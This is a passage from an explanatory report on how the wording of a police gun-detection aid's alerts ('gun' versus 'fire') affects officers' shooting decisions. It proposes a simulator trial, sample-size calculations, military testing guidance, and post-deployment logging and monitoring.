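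### A rehearsed response to each message

The instruction "verify" doesn't specify an action, which may be why it failed. An officer with half a second to respond needs a specific movement that he has practised until it is automatic. But if he practises shooting whenever he hears "gun", the training teaches him to treat a description as a command.

| Message | What the officer practises | When he should disregard it |
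|---|---|---|
| "Gun" | Move towards cover and look at the hand | He can see clearly that the object is something else |
| "Phone" | Take the finger off the trigger and keep watching the hand | He can see a gun pointing at someone |
| Tone for "no view" | Carry on as if there were no aid | Never |
| Silence | Carry on as if there were no aid | Never |

These drills are useful even when the message is wrong. An officer who moves behind a car after a false "gun" message loses little, and Taylor's experiment with gun position suggests that a tactic can prevent much of the harm from a false message. Researchers would still have to test whether officers can follow the drills under stress.

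Training should also cover the conditions in which officers should rely less on the aid, such as rain, darkness or a partly hidden hand. A short list is better than a general warning, and officers should go through it before a shift, when they have time to think. If the aid is unreliable in the rain, the department could switch it off when it rains so that officers don't have to remember to rely on it less.

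Officers also need regular practice without the aid, or they will start to lose the skills they need when it fails. Hawley and colleagues argue that armies should treat supervising automation as a separate job, and select and train people for it.

### A trial of six conditions

None of the studies described so far compared a description with a command at a realistic deadline, so the main question remains open. A trial in a shooting simulator could make that comparison. Researchers would randomly assign trained officers to six groups, and every group would see the same 40 scenes. In half of them a man would draw a gun, and in the other half a phone.

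| Group | When the aid detects a gun | When the aid detects a phone |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | Nothing |
| Status | "Gun" | "Phone" |
| Likelihood | "Probably gun" | "Probably phone" |
| Recommendation | "Recommend fire" | "Recommend hold" |
| "Fire" | "Fire" | Neutral tone |
| "Hold fire" | Neutral tone | "Hold fire" |

All five aids would use the same classifier and cut-off. The tones ensure that each group with an aid can tell which object the aid has detected, which avoids the imbalance in the crisis-line experiment. The aid would be wrong in 4 of the 40 scenes, misidentifying two phones as guns and two guns as phones. Everyone with an aid would learn in advance that it is right nine times in ten, so "probably" would add no information. A likelihood display with several levels would carry more information than the other messages, so it needs a separate test.

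A department would set a stricter cut-off for an aid that says "fire", so testing every group with the same cut-off wouldn't match real use. But if the cut-offs differed, nobody could tell whether the wording or the cut-off had caused a difference in shootings.

The delay between the object appearing and the message starting should match the time a real system would need to recognise the object. In the scenes with guns, the man would fire about half a second after the gun came into view, and an officer who fired later than that would be scored as having missed the threat. Many officers would probably have decided whether to shoot before they heard the message, so the trial might find that no wording makes a difference at this speed. This would be useful to know because it would remove the main argument for accepting the risks of "fire". A separate trial could test messages that arrive before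 the man moves, and an air-defence version could give crews a minute to decide.

Four extra scenes should show an armed person who threatens nobody, such as a plain-clothes officer holding up a badge. In these scenes "gun" would be accurate, but "fire" would be wrong even though the aid had classified the weapon correctly. Testing only with gunmen and people holding phones would not reveal this weakness of commands.

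The main results would be the share of unarmed people shot, the share of threats missed and each officer's response time. For each group, researchers would also calculate d', which measures how well officers distinguish armed from unarmed people, and the decision threshold, which measures how much evidence they need before they shoot. Because half of the people in the scenes are armed, researchers would have to reweight the errors to match the share of people who are armed where officers would use the aid.

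Testers should report results separately for right and wrong advice, because a single accuracy score can hide the difference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but made no significant difference on those it got wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as separate failures, so the trial should count both. An officer has no time to answer both before and after the advice, so the trial has to compare officers who receive advice with a group that has no aid. If 16 per cent of the group without the aid shoot a man holding a phone, and 30 per cent of another group shoot the same man after a false "gun" message, the message caused the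 14-point increase.

To measure racial differences, researchers would film each scene twice, with actors of different races making the same movements with the same object. They would show each officer one version at random. They would mainly check whether a wording widens or narrows the gap in how often officers shoot unarmed Black and unarmed white people.

Researchers should also check whether officers noticed the message. In work for the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers observed people's choices about lethal force in realistic simulations and concluded that users of a decision aid may not always consider its output. If officers don't respond to "fire" because they didn't hear it through the earpiece, the trial can't show how the wording affects them.

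### How many scenes and officers

The number of scenes depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose one wording leads officers to act on wrong advice 9.0 per cent of the time and another 3.9 per cent. These are the figures for civilians and West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues, borrowed here only as an example of a difference worth finding. The number of scenes with wrong advice that each group needs is

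n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average, 6.45 per cent. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The answer is about 363.

The formula assumes that scenes are independent, but decisions by the same officer resemble each other. If each officer judges m scenes, researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one officer's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different officers' decisions) to 1 (identical). With four wrong-advice scenes per officer and a ρ of 0.2, the number of scenes needed per group rises from 363 to 581, which requires about 146 officers per group, or 876 in total. The 0.2 is a guess that researchers should replace with an estimate from a pilot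 study. Comparing each of the five wordings with no aid also makes a false finding more likely, because it involves five tests. Using a stricter 1 per cent significance level to correct for this would raise the total to about 1,300 officers.

That is roughly twice the number in the Milwaukee simulator study, so several departments would have to take part. Making the aid wrong in eight scenes instead of four would cut the 876 to about 654, but the aid would then be right only 80 per cent of the time, and officers might trust it less. Another option is to drop some groups, keeping "gun", "phone", "fire" and "hold fire", which matter most for choosing between descriptions and commands. Measuring racial differences takes the most data, because detecting a change in a gap takes about four times as many scenes as detecting an overall change of the same size.

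A developer can test the machine alone by running it on harmless cases and counting how often it gives a false "fire". If the true rate of such errors is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3,000. A developer who sees no false "fire" in 3,000 cases can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If there is one error, the same claim requires about 4,740 cases in total.

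The test is demanding, since even an aid with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make at least one error in 3,000 cases about a quarter of the time. The cases also have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from one video are closer to a single case. To support a claim about performance at night, testers need 3,000 cases at night.

Even so, passing this test doesn't show that the aid is safe. A city with 100,000 harmless encounters a year could have nearly 100 false "fire" messages at a rate just under 1 in 1,000. How many of those lead to a death depends on how often officers obey them, so the trial with officers is also needed.

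### What a simulator can't show

Officers in a simulator know that nobody will die. They also expect a threat, because half of the people in the scenes are armed, whereas a patrol officer may go years without facing a gun. Fear may narrow attention or make sounds seem muffled, so officers who hear "phone" clearly in a quiet room may not hear it on the street. Researchers can't reproduce the danger, but they can add noise, exertion and long uneventful stretches.

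A simulator is therefore better for ranking wordings than for predicting deaths. But the ranking could change under real fear, for example if frightened officers obey commands more readily than calm ones.

The machine, at least, can be tested on real encounters by running it without showing anyone the output, as Piedmont Airlines did with its collision-avoidance prototype. Investigators could later compare the recorded messages with body-camera footage and the objects officers recovered. This would reveal false alarms caused by real streets and weather, at no risk to anyone.

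### Official test guidance

The US military has detailed rules for testing AI, but none requires comparing different wordings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which examines how a system performs in realistic use. Testers must evaluate the interface, the response time, how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A trial comparing "gun" with "fire" would fit easily within these requirements.

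The manual also requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. For a gun detector, those might include new phones, unusual lighting and toy weapons. Without such a set, a developer could tune the aid until it passed the 3,000 cases and still learn little about how it would perform on new ones.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier stages of development. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It recommends involving testers from the start and testing "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how well the system performs. Starting early is particularly useful for wording, because a word is easier to change before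 thousands of people have trained on it.

The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and the guidebook leaves it to later editions. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon plans to use AI agents for decision support from campaign planning through "kill chain execution", according to Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*. General testing rules still cover these agents, but the manual's AI procedures don't cover a language model that writes a recommendation to strike. The Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office, and could use that revision to close the gap.

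The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not reflect its operational performance. For example, officers could shoot more unarmed people after a detector becomes more accurate if they check its messages less. None of this guidance binds police forces, but a city could write the same requirements into its contract with a supplier.

### Logs and monitoring after fielding

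Both the aid and its users can change after a trial. Software updates, new cameras and new phone models affect what the aid detects. Users may also stop checking an aid that has been right for months, a habit that an article from West Point's Modern War Institute calls "accept-and-forget thinking". The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the incoming data and criteria for when to test again. Under the manual, testers also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

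Monitoring depends on a log of every message. Each entry should contain the image, the score, the cut-off, the software version, the exact words, and when the aid sent the message and the officer's earpiece played it. It should also record what the officer did and what the object turned out to be. If people relay the message, the log should record everyone who receives it. At Kenwood High School, such a log would have identified the people who had received the alert but not the cancellation.

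When the aid misses a gun, it sends no message, so the message log doesn't show the miss. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of footage from periods when the aid sent no messages. They should include encounters in which nobody fired, since shootings are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Suppose the department expects 79 of every 100 alerts to be right and finds that only 65 of the last 100 were. If the aid's accuracy hadn't changed, a result that bad would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the department would have good reason to suspend the alerts and investigate.

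Officers need monitoring too. Every few months, the department could test them in new simulator scenes that include some false messages and compare the results with the original trial. It shouldn't send false messages during patrols, because an officer might act on one.

A change of wording should trigger a new test, just as a change of software does. Replacing "possible handgun" with "gun" to save a second removes the officer's only sign that the identification is uncertain. The department should also decide before the first patrol which events would take the aid out of service. For an aid that says "fire", a single false message to an officer facing a harmless person would be a reasonable basis for withdrawing it, whether or not the officer fired.
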